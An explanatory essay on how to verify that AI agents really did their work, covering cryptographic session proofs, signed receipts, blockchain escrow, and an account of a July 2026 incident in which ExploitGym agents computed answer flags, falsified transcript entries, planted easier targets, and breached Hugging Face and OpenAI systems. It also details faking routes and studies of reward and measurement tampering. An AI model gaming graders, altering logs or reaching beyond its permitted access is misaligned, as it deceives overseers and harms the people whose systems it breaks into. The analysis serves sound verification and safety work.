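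A valid tag convinces the visitor that a message came from the bank, because only the two of them hold the keys and the visitor knows it didn't write the message itself. An outsider can't rule that out, since an agent visiting the site could write "Refunded: £40", encrypt it with the session keys and attach a valid tag. The bank's signature doesn't help, because it covers only the opening exchange and not the pages that follow.

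### Splitting the visitor's key

TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a system from researchers at Cornell, avoid this problem by splitting the visitor's side of the session between two parties. The agent holds one share of the key, and the shop or a notary can hold the other. If it's a notary, they sign a statement for the shop to read later. The bank doesn't have to change anything.

The split works roughly like this, using tiny numbers and arithmetic modulo 101:

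1. The agent picks a secret number, 5, and works out 2⁵, which is 32. The notary picks 7 and works out 2⁷, which is 27. The agent multiplies the two results and sends the bank 56.
2. The bank picks 9 and works out 2⁹, which is 7. It signs this number and sends it back, and the notary checks the signature.
3. The bank raises 56 to the power of 9 and gets 54, the secret behind the session keys.
4. The agent raises 7 to the power of 5 and gets 41. The notary raises 7 to the power of 7 and gets 90. Multiplied together, these also make 54.

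This works because

$$(2^5 \cdot 2^7)^9 = (2^9)^5 \cdot (2^9)^7$$

With numbers as large as those in real systems, neither the agent nor the notary can work out the shared secret alone, and neither shows the other its share. They encrypt the agent's request to the bank using secure two-party computation, a method for calculating with two secrets while keeping both hidden, so the notary never learns the agent's password.

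In DECO, the agent has to commit to the bank's encrypted reply before the notary releases the other share of the key. Once the agent has the whole key, it could forge a convincing reply, but by then it has committed to the real one. The agent can then reveal a single line of the page, or give a zero-knowledge proof that the payment was at least £40. TLSNotary is broadly similar.

If the shop holds the second share, it has to trust the bank, the system of website certificates and the software, but not a notary. If a notary holds the share, the shop has to trust the notary as well, because a notary and an agent working together have the whole key and can write whatever they like. The shop should therefore choose the notary itself.

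The proof also covers only what the site sent, which may include text the agent wrote. Many banks let people type a reference when they make a payment, so an agent could pay the customer 1p with the reference "REFUNDED £40.00" and reveal only that line. The shop has to check which part of the page the line came from.

### Receipts from the service that acted

A signed receipt is simpler, if the payment service offers one. The service signs it with a private key that it doesn't share, so the agent can't use a real receipt to forge another. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, even years later.

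The shop still has to check exactly what the service signed. "Request accepted" may only mean that the payment is in a queue. "Money sent" is stronger evidence, but the customer's bank could still reject the payment. The receipt also needs the order number, amount, recipient and time, so the agent can't reuse an old one.

The survey *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem in x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for services over the web. In the default setup, a payment for one item could buy a different item at the same price. The problem went away when the payer also signed a commitment to the particular request. Requiring payment first stopped anyone from getting something free, but a buyer could still pay and receive nothing. The survey notes that x402 and Google's payment protocol AP2 authorise payments without establishing that anyone did the work.

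### Escrow with an evaluator

In escrow, a third party holds the customer's money until the work is done. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to do this on Ethereum, a public blockchain on which small programs can hold and pay out money.

A client creates a job, chooses an evaluator and pays the budget into the program. A provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a hash. Only the evaluator can then mark the job complete, which pays the provider. The evaluator can also reject the work, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund. The standard includes no appeals process.

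The program checks that an approval came from the evaluator, but not that the work is good. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject any work. The client can be its own evaluator, and nothing in the sample code stops one party from playing all three roles. If the shop let its agent hire help this way, the agent could hire itself, approve its own work and keep the money, and the public record would look the same as for an honest job.

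The evaluator can also be a program. Sun and colleagues compared three designs on tasks with a checkable answer, such as computing the hash of a document.

| Evaluator | Bad submissions paid | Good submissions paid |
|---|---|---|
| An account whose owner decides | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A checking program that only its operator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A checking program that the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

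The researchers scripted the evaluators' behaviour, so the first row shows what the escrow allows, not how often real evaluators cheat. The checking program stopped every bad payment, but half the good work went unpaid when the provider had to wait for the operator to start the check. Letting the provider start it fixed the problem.

Most paid work is harder to check than a hash. For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues suggest relying on evaluators with good reputations or requiring evaluators to put up a stake. The reputations could come from ERC-8004, a related standard with three public registries that record agents' identities, client feedback and independent checks of the agents' work.

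*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004 on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It counted more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% on each chain had a valid registration file listing a service. It found no confirmed live version of the registry for independent checks. The feedback registry was heavily used, but its ratings were unreliable. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six US cents, and between 59% and 91% of reviewers looked like coordinated fakes. On two of the chains, removing those reviewers left more than three-quarters of the rated agents with no feedback.

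*AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements showing that over 98% of feedback records contain neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task.

ERC-8183 is still a draft, and there is little public evidence of how much people use it. The developer page *erc8183 0.5.0* on docs.rs lists a live contract on the Monad blockchain but doesn't show how many jobs have gone through it.

### What makes an attester useful

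An attester is whoever makes the statement that the shop relies on. If the shop receives a "yes" but the customer has no refund, there are four possible explanations. The attester never said it, said it about something else, was mistaken or lied. A useful attester therefore meets four conditions:

- its signing key and its channel to the verifier are beyond the agent's reach
- its statement identifies this task and a time
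- it observes the outcome itself
- it gains nothing from a false yes

Parmalat's letter failed as confirmation because Bank of America never received the question. An agent can impersonate a bank in much the same way, and it can easily set up an email address or a lookalike website. The shop should take the bank's address and public key from its own records, never from the agent's message.

Even a genuine statement about the right task can go out of date. The bank could confirm a £40 payment at noon and the agent could cancel it at one o'clock, so the shop needs the bank to confirm that the payment still stands once it can no longer be reversed.

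A third party that hasn't checked the outcome may just repeat what the agent supplied. An honest bank would confirm the 1p payment with the misleading reference in this way. The trustee's confirmations gave only a total and no traceable individual payments. Asking the third party for details that the agent hasn't provided, such as the transaction number and the exact time, makes repetition harder.

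The last condition has to hold for the person who answers as well as the organisation. The Philippine banks had nothing obvious to gain from inventing deposits for Wirecard, but some of their junior staff helped produce the documents. In ERC-8183, the sample code can pay the evaluator a percentage of the budget for approving a job and nothing for rejecting it. With a 5% fee on a £3,000 job, the evaluator would earn £150 for approving it.

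Besides bribery, *SoK* (April 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, lists attackers who flood the pool with fake evaluators, act as both provider and evaluator, or slip a malicious evaluator into a job. One proposal in a forum discussion of *ERC-8183* is to assign evaluators at random, with better odds for those who stake more, so that the client can't pick a friend.

Sun and colleagues work out how large a stake has to be to deter bribery. Suppose a false approval is worth $g$ to the attacker and needs $t$ evaluators to agree, and each one who lies has a probability $q$ of losing a stake $b$. Bribery doesn't pay if

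$$b > \frac{g}{tq}$$

For a £3,000 job with three evaluators and a 10% chance of punishment, each evaluator has to stake more than £10,000. This assumes that evaluators care only about money and that the lost stakes don't return to the attacker. It also assumes that somebody can prove an evaluator lied, which is difficult when quality is a matter of opinion.

Adding evaluators also does less than it seems to against honest mistakes, because they may all make the same one. If $n$ evaluators are equally error-prone and each pair's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, Sun and colleagues treat them as equivalent to

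$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.25, nine evaluators are worth three independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than four. If all nine read only the agent's own report, the correlation could be close to 1, and the shop might as well have asked one of them.

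## The answer strings in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation

A verifier can sometimes check work without a bank or an evaluator by hiding a secret that only successful work should reach. Suppose the shop pays a contractor to inspect a locked stockroom. The manager writes eight random letters on the back wall beforehand and asks the contractor for them afterwards. There are about 209 billion possible strings, so a contractor who reports the right one almost certainly didn't guess.

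The right string doesn't show how the contractor got it, and the contractor may never have gone in. Someone on the staff could have read the letters out over the phone, or another contractor could have passed them on. If the manager picks the letters by a rule, the contractor could have worked out the rule.

Security researchers use such secrets, called flags, to test whether someone can break into a program. ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks for AI agents, uses them too. Each task gives the agent a flaw in a target program to turn into a working attack, which should be the only way to get the flag.

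Suppose agents exploit the named flaw in a share $e$ of runs, and get the flag some other way in a share $o$ of the remaining runs. The share of correct flags that agents earned as intended is then

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)\,o}$$

If $e$ is 20% and $o$ is 1%, about 96% of correct flags are genuine. If $o$ rises to 50%, only a third are genuine. If the task is impossible, $e$ is 0 and every correct flag is fake, however rare the other routes are.

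### Tasks with no solution

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later investigated what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the named flaw. These programs were included by mistake, because it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw allows an attack.

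OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before July none of the company's models had produced a correct flag for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If that figure is right and 30% of the tasks have no intended solution, models had already returned correct flags for roughly 70 or more of the tasks without one.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet, but they shared a service for installing software, and some agents found they could leave each other messages there. Earlier agents had done the same in May and June. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after agents took it over and caused an outage, which also wiped the old messages. One of its teams had noticed messages between agents in late May, but the people handling the outage didn't realize how much the agents were communicating.

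The main message board in the July incident started on the evening of 8 July, when an agent asked for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it.

### A second check that didn't exist

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that the flags weren't random. ExploitGym derived them from details of each task and a default value, and the method was public. Another agent later extracted a real flag from its target and found that it matched the one computed with this method. From then on, agents could produce the correct flag for any task without attacking anything.

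An agent that submitted its computed flag would have passed, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, which includes a second check on whether the agent used the named flaw. They expected a language model to read the record of their run and disqualify them. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its computed flag, because the record would show that it had the answer too early. Some warned newcomers not to look at their computed flags.

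So the agents set out to defeat a check that OpenAI hadn't built. One agent coordinated much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. It considered three approaches: replacing the target program with an exploitable one, altering the record of what agents had done, and interfering with the grading.

Expecting a check made agents wary of the easiest fake, but it also made more damaging fakes seem worthwhile. Wijk and colleagues didn't establish how many agents submitted computed flags in the end. OpenAI says the agents' efforts didn't improve their scores.

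### The search for the grader

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents broke into the company's production servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they had downloaded four private code repositories and run their own code on 41 machines or containers that process datasets by the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

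About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this period, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Around 60 mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' runs, though some of these may also have been looking for clues about the scoring. The researchers had no time to check the classifications closely, but the agents' reasoning often supports them. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a genuine solution.

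Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but most joined anyway, many with only a vague hope of finding something useful to the group. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, so it isn't clear whether they would eventually have found what they wanted.

### OpenAI's own systems

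The activity continued after Hugging Face had blocked the agents' access. On 13 July, agents again gained administrator access to the software service. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain that access.

OpenAI reports that agents then gained administrator access to a research cluster (a group of linked computers) and read 956 stored secrets, including access keys. In the ExploitGym environment, an agent also took control of the connections to a live challenge machine. A security alert that day prompted an investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the runs a few hours later. It connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. It says customer data was unaffected.

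### Which evidence held

The flag was only one of several things that a verifier could have looked at, and some of the others did much better.

| Evidence | What it should have shown | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The flag | The agent exploited the named flaw | No, agents could compute it within hours |
| The record of commands | What the agent ran and what came back | Mostly, but about 7% of the transcripts examined had small alterations |
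| Earlier log entries | When the agent first saw the flag | Apparently, up to 13 July |
| The target program | The agent attacked the original program | Apparently, up to 13 July, but less certain after that |
| The record of reasoning | Why the agent acted as it did | Apparently, and agents showed little interest in changing it |

A log is good evidence only if its entries were true when the system wrote them and nobody has changed or removed them since. There is a standard way to protect old entries. Write $e_i$ for the $i$th entry and give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

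$$h_i = \mathrm{Hash}(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Changing entry 40 changes its fingerprint and every later one, so a copy of the latest fingerprint kept out of the agent's reach will expose the change. But this doesn't help if entry 40 was false from the start, because a false entry also gets a valid fingerprint.

In July, agents developed ways to add false new entries to the record, so that it showed a different command or result from the real one. Wijk and colleagues found clear alterations in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and they expect the real number to be somewhat higher because their search missed some cases. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The agents' preparations remained visible in the record, so a careful reader could have seen that later entries were unreliable.

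OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering attempts the company observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the graders and monitors read a different copy or OpenAI was describing other attempts. Since Wijk and colleagues received transcripts with altered output, it seems safer to assume that an agent with enough access can falsify new entries.

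Old entries were harder to change. A poisoned agent needed to remove the record of when it first saw its flag, and adding false entries couldn't do that. Some agents deleted copies of the log on their own machines, although they realised that the real record was probably elsewhere. Others looked for ways to remove recent entries from the real record. The investigators found no sign that any agent had succeeded by 13 July. A successful attempt might have removed its own traces, but the investigators would have expected to see some partly successful ones too.

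The agents also built easier versions of many target programs and placed copies where OpenAI's systems might have loaded them. Neither investigation found a case in which the systems loaded one. An agent that attacked such a copy could have used the named flaw and captured the right flag, and the record of its commands would have been accurate. A verifier therefore has to confirm which program the agent attacked as well as how.

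According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent captured a flag with a working exploit on 19 July, 34 minutes after agents took control of the connections to a live challenge machine. OpenAI describes this as solving the intended challenge, which may well be right. But the timeline doesn't identify the machine that held the flag, and the flag would look the same whether or not the agent had solved the intended challenge.

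The agents' written reasoning was unusually informative. They openly discussed their plans to fool the grader, apparently because they didn't expect it to read their reasoning. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning. The company says that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement after the fact, and agents that expected a grader to read their reasoning might write it differently.

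### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid but with free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the scope, which ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later. Their findings therefore don't cover the compromise of OpenAI's systems on 19 July, the quality of its safeguards or its plans for fixing them.

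OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They estimate that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of agents' activity on the main message board. Most transcripts had small gaps, and some communication took place elsewhere. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit it, but the investigators think significant changes are unlikely.

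Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one review of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code didn't make clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but weren't confident they would have caught any.

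Despite these limits, there is little doubt that agents computed the flags and discussed them repeatedly. The claim that nobody altered earlier entries is less certain because it depends much more on how complete the data was and how well the reviewing agents searched it.

### When giving up earns nothing

As with the refund to a closed account, the downside of faking an impossible task has to outweigh the whole reward. In July, the actual downside was close to zero, since an agent only had to compute the flag and submit it. But the agents acted on the downside they expected, which included the chance of disqualification.

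Let a pass be worth $V$ and let producing the fake cost $c$. The verifier catches the fake with probability $d$, in which case the agent loses the reward and pays a further penalty $P$. An agent that stops and says the task is impossible gets $s$. Stopping is better than faking if

$$c + d(V+P) > V - s$$

Suppose a pass earns a reward of 10, a fake takes no effort to produce, and the check catches nine fakes in ten. If failing is the only punishment and stopping earns nothing, faking earns 1 on average, so it is still more rewarding than stopping. A further penalty of 2 for each caught fake would lower that average to −0.8, making stopping the better choice. Alternatively, a reward of 2 for honestly reporting that the task is broken would make reporting more rewarding than faking.

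A larger penalty deters an agent only if the evidence survives. If the agent can remove all of it at a cost of 2, then $d$ is 0 and the penalty drops out of the inequality. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) proves that no penalty or rate of auditing deters every type of agent when erasing the evidence costs less than the agent gains from the violation.

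The inequality understates the problem here because it treats each agent separately. Agents that thought they were already poisoned had little left to lose, and some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the grader. One agent that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Working together also spread the effort of finding a fake. If a method takes 1,000 units of effort to develop, it isn't worthwhile for a single agent that stands to gain 10. If 700 agents share the work, each contributes less than 1.5 units. The agents didn't divide the work nearly that evenly, and they never found a general way to fool the check they imagined, but every agent that read the board had access to the discoveries posted there.

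### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off access to the internal model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

Some of the causes went back to training. In one earlier task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. A fake that passes in training makes that score wrong, and the reward also makes similar behaviour more likely later.

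OpenAI is now making wider use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which raises both $d$ and $s$ in the inequality. This grading is close to the check that the agents wrongly expected in July, so it will need records that agents can't falsify. The graders also need a way to tell a broken task from one that the agent merely found difficult, which ExploitGym couldn't always do.

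OpenAI is also reducing what agents can reach. It removed the shared software service from the research environment involved and is moving high-risk work into more isolated virtual machines with tighter network limits. Separately, it is training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

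## How wider access weakens each signal

After the July incident, OpenAI took away some of its agents' access. Restricting access protects some signals more than others. An agent with a database password could fake a row in that database, but the password wouldn't help it fake a Lean proof.

### A ladder of access

The cases so far involve seven kinds of access, listed here roughly from the one that every agent has to those that owners usually guard most closely:

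1. writing text
2. changing files in the agent's own workspace
3. sharing a machine with the grader
4. holding credentials to the system of record
5. influencing outside people or firms
6. reaching signing keys or hardware
7. shaping the definition of the task

The order is only approximate. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue against ranking agents on a single scale of autonomy. They separate what an agent has authority to change, how long its goals and credentials last, and how directly it affects the outside world. For example, an agent can hold the shop's payment password without having access to the grader's machine. In their review of research up to August 2026, the evidence that agents can do more is better than the evidence that anyone can independently verify what they did.

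Permissions can also matter in combination. Wang and colleagues note that internet access may not help an agent cheat if there is nothing useful online, but an agent can chain several such flaws together. A manager who considers each permission separately could therefore miss the easiest way to fake a signal.

The highest level of access is often the easiest for an agent to get. A manager who would never give an agent access to a signing key may readily ask it to write the tests for its own work.

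The table gives the lowest rung at which faking each signal looks easier than doing an ordinary, possible task. It assumes that an agent on one rung also has the access of every rung below, and that the verifier has set up each signal sensibly. The last column is a judgement based on the cases, since nobody has measured how much effort most of these fakes take.

| Signal | What ties it to the outcome | Trusted base | Lowest rung |
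|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored job application | The effort of writing it | The applicant | 1 |
| Agent's own report | The agent's honesty | The agent | 1 |
| Tests run alongside the agent's code | Wrong code fails on the tested inputs | The tests, the testing software and the shared machine | 2 |
| Tests on random inputs, kept apart from the code | Wrong code gives wrong answers often enough to notice | The grader, its reference answers and the separation | 3 |
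| Hidden answer string | Only successful work should reach it | The string's secrecy and the target program | 2 in ExploitGym, 3 for a random string |
| Database check | The record changes when the outcome occurs | The database, its write permissions and the expected state | 4 |
| Third-party confirmation | The third party sees the outcome | Its staff, its records and its channel to the verifier | 5 |
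| Hardware attestation | The chip identifies the program that ran | The chip, the manufacturer's keys and the building's security | 6, or 5 if the stakes justify a bribe |
| Cryptographic proof of a computation | A false result fails almost every random check | The hash function, the verifier's software and the choice of program and input | 7 |
| Lean proof checked by several kernels | Every step follows by the rules of logic | One correct kernel, the sandbox and the formal statement | 7, or 2 while one file can fool every kernel |

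Ordinary tests rank as low as rung 2 because the grader itself brings the agent's files onto its machine, as it did with the settings file that defeated SWE-bench.

A database check holds until rung 4, but that is where many useful agents work, including any whose job is to update orders.

The bank's entry of 5 is too low for a £40 refund, because bribing a clerk would cost far more than paying the refund. It is too high if the shop gets the bank's email address from the agent, because the agent could supply a false address just by writing text, much as Parmalat did.

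Lean has two entries because the Collatz disproof needed no special access. Anyone who could submit a file could exploit the same bug until the maintainers fixed it.

If the task is impossible, an agent may start faking the signal at a lower level of access, because faking no longer has to be easier than doing the task honestly.

### Strong evidence for a narrow claim

The signals that are hardest to fake usually prove the least about the task. An agent's own report is easy to fake, but it can cover the whole task, including whether the customer was satisfied. A bank can confirm that £40 arrived, but not that the shop owed it. A cryptographic proof shows that one program produced a particular output from one input, but someone still has to check what that output shows about the task.

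Write $C$ for the claim that a signal establishes and $O$ for the outcome. Among the signals that a verifier accepts,

$$P(\text{not } O) \le P(\text{not } C) + P(C \text{ and not } O)$$

Suppose the agent sends the shop cryptographic proofs of its delivery simulation. False proofs practically never pass, so the first term is close to zero. But one time in 20, the agent leaves the most expensive routes out of the input. About 5% of the accepted figures are therefore wrong, and a stronger proof system wouldn't change that. If the shop took the delivery records from its own system and used a method that let 1% of false results through, its evidence would be better even though the check is much weaker.

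An agent looking for the easiest fake will therefore often provide real proof of something other than the assigned task. Karazoupis's flawed version of Goldbach's conjecture had a valid proof. A 1p payment with the reference "REFUNDED £40.00" would be a real payment. In July, agents planted easier copies of target programs, and attacking one would have been a real attack on the wrong program.

The shop can broaden the condition it checks, for example to include the right amount, card and customer. Each addition closes a gap but can itself be written incorrectly, and a long formal statement can be almost as hard to check as the work itself.

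Byte-for-byte matching of a rebuilt game partly escapes this trade-off, because it covers everything the game does and is still hard to fake.

### When two checks fail together

A shop might require both a database row and a confirmation from the bank. If each check misses 1% of fakes and their failures are independent, only 0.01% of fakes get past both. More generally, if each check misses a share $p$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

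$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 1%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance that both checks are defeated to 0.11%, 11 times the rate for independent checks. If every route that defeats one check also defeats the other, the correlation is 1 and the second check adds nothing, because the rate is back to the 1% for a single check.

Even that may be too optimistic, because a miss rate applies to a particular mix of fakes, and an agent can choose which kind to make. If the 1% that pass all use the same trick, an agent that knows the trick could pass every time.

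Faking costs are more useful here. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the costs of faking each signal alone and $F_{12}$ the cost of faking both. Any fake that passes both checks also passes the harder one. If the agent can carry out the two separate fakes without one spoiling the other, then

$$\max(F_1, F_2) \le F_{12} \le F_1 + F_2$$

If faking the row takes 1 unit of effort and faking the bank's confirmation takes 500, faking both takes between 500 and 501. The row therefore does little to deter a deliberate cheat, though comparing it with the bank's confirmation will still catch honest mistakes. Two checks that take 300 and 400 units to fake separately might take 700 together, or only 400 if a stolen administrator password gives access to both.

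Real checks can be far from independent, as panels of AI judges show. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

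The average correlation between the nine judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula that Sun and colleagues use for evaluators, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and five would be equivalent to almost two. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11.

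People also disagree on some of these pairs, so an "error" may just be a minority view. Most of the judges are also old, but newer ones won't necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more of their mistakes when they were more accurate or came from the same developer.

An average correlation can also hide the cases that matter most. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes judges that tend to fail together on all cases from those that tend to do so only on one vulnerable group. An agent trying to fake completion would benefit from finding that group.

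Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when an agent searches for errors that judges share. Suppose it drafts $K$ versions of a report and submits the one with the highest average score. If the judges' errors average zero and follow a bell curve, the winning score overstates the report's quality, on average, by at most

$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the panel's average error. Take nine judges whose errors each have a standard deviation of one point, with Kohli's correlation. For 1,000 drafts, the limit is about 2.5 points. It would be 1.2 if the errors were independent. Adding any number of equally correlated judges would bring it down only to 2.3.

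Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone. If every judge gives two extra points for a confident tone, the scores look the same as they would if confident reports were two points better. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the panel, such as the bank's record of a refund.

### Detecting tampering from inside a model

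Another approach is to look for signs of tampering in an AI model's internal processing. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), which defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to give the illusion of a good result. At the time, they had to write most of the tampering themselves.

"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" introduces four datasets whose examples each have a true outcome and several measurements of it. In the simplest, a short computer program starts with a diamond in a vault, and a "robber" and a "protector" then make changes. Three measurements report the highest shine in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". All three can indicate that the diamond is there when it is gone. For example, the robber might swap it for an equally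 hard rock while the protector rewrites the functions that report the shine and the contents.

The second dataset contains stories that GPT-4 wrote about an AI system that has to reach a profit target. GPT-4 also predicted what an auditor in each story would find by looking at the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. In some stories, the AI system misses the target and forges the evidence, including a copy of the bank's website. The third dataset is an artificial puzzle about edits to a text. In the fourth, the measurements are test results and the outcome is whether a piece of code is correct.

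Each dataset has a trusted part without tampering and an untrusted part where tampering sometimes occurs. The detector has no labels showing which untrusted examples are fake. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, hoping it would need to compute internally whether the diamond was still there. They then tried several ways of extracting that information.

The most successful technique overall used examples where the measurements disagreed, which suggests that someone tampered with only some of them. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell these examples from trusted ones. They then applied it to examples where every measurement looked good. The score was the chance that the detector rated a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing would score 50%.

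| Dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Profit stories | The disagreement probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text puzzle | The disagreement probe beat the baselines but fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers |
| Code correctness | No technique did better than the simplest baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about the diamonds. It says in one place that the four techniques nearly matched a detector trained on the true answers, and in another that they didn't come close. The failure on code matters more, because the code dataset was closest to a problem developers were likely to face. Roger and colleagues weren't sure whether the techniques or the dataset caused the failure. The code examples contained no half-successful tampering, so the probe had little to learn from.

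The models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and none was trying to avoid detection. Other researchers were slow to use the datasets. Later benchmarks, including Roth and colleagues' planted-folder test, recorded what real agents did instead of using prepared examples.

The crude alterations in the July transcripts fit the idea that failed tampering leaves traces, but they are weak support for it because a successful alteration might leave nothing to find.

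### Why an agent might tamper with its reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when tampering helps an agent maximise its reward. They call an event an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and it increases the agent's reward.

In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's actions to its reward. Without such a path, the agent has no reason to interfere, however capable it is. When there is a path, the agent may have a reason to interfere, but the diagram alone isn't enough to establish that it does.

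The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes an agent that pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid. It earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. With one diamond and three rocks, the most it can earn honestly is 1. But the agent can also step on a tile that reverses the sign of a reward. If it does this for rocks, it can push everything into the goal area and earn 4.

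The survey lists three ways to tamper, each matching a rung on the ladder. The agent can rewrite the reward function, as when the shop's agent rewrites the verifier's script (rung 3). It can falsify the function's inputs, as when it writes a false database row (rung 4). Or it can influence the people whose feedback trains the function (rung 5).

The remedies work by removing arrows from the causal diagram. For example, an agent could judge every plan by the reward function it has now. Pushing three rocks into the goal area would then earn a reward of −3 even if the agent planned to reverse the reward's sign first, so it would gain nothing by reversing it. This doesn't prevent false inputs, which need a separate remedy. It also works only if the agent chooses plans this way, and we can't assume that a language model trained on its scores does.

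Everitt and colleagues thought the agents of their time were mostly unable to tamper seriously. That has not been a safe assumption since July 2026.

### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper even if its reward were accurate. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and gives it to the agent as a reward.

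The agent has to work out whether the reward depends on the state of the world or on the number the camera records, since everything it has observed so far fits both. It could test this by holding a piece of paper with "1" on it in front of the camera. If that produces a reward of 1, the agent has learned that it can get the reward without improving the world. The same ambiguity arises whenever a completion signal stands in for an outcome.

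The argument depends on six assumptions. The table compares them with the agents of 2026.

| Assumption about an advanced agent | Do present agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment | Partly. The July agents worked out how to compute the flags, but also believed in a check that didn't exist |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly | Partly. Many July agents put great effort into learning about the scoring, with only a vague hope of success |
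| It has no strong built-in preference for the intended goal over the signal | Unclear, and it seems to vary between models |
| It can test cheaply which of the two earns the reward | Often, in training. Changing a test may take one command |
| If nobody can show that a feat is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | Unknown. This is mostly a claim about the world |
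| It can beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | Not reliably. Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped the July agents |

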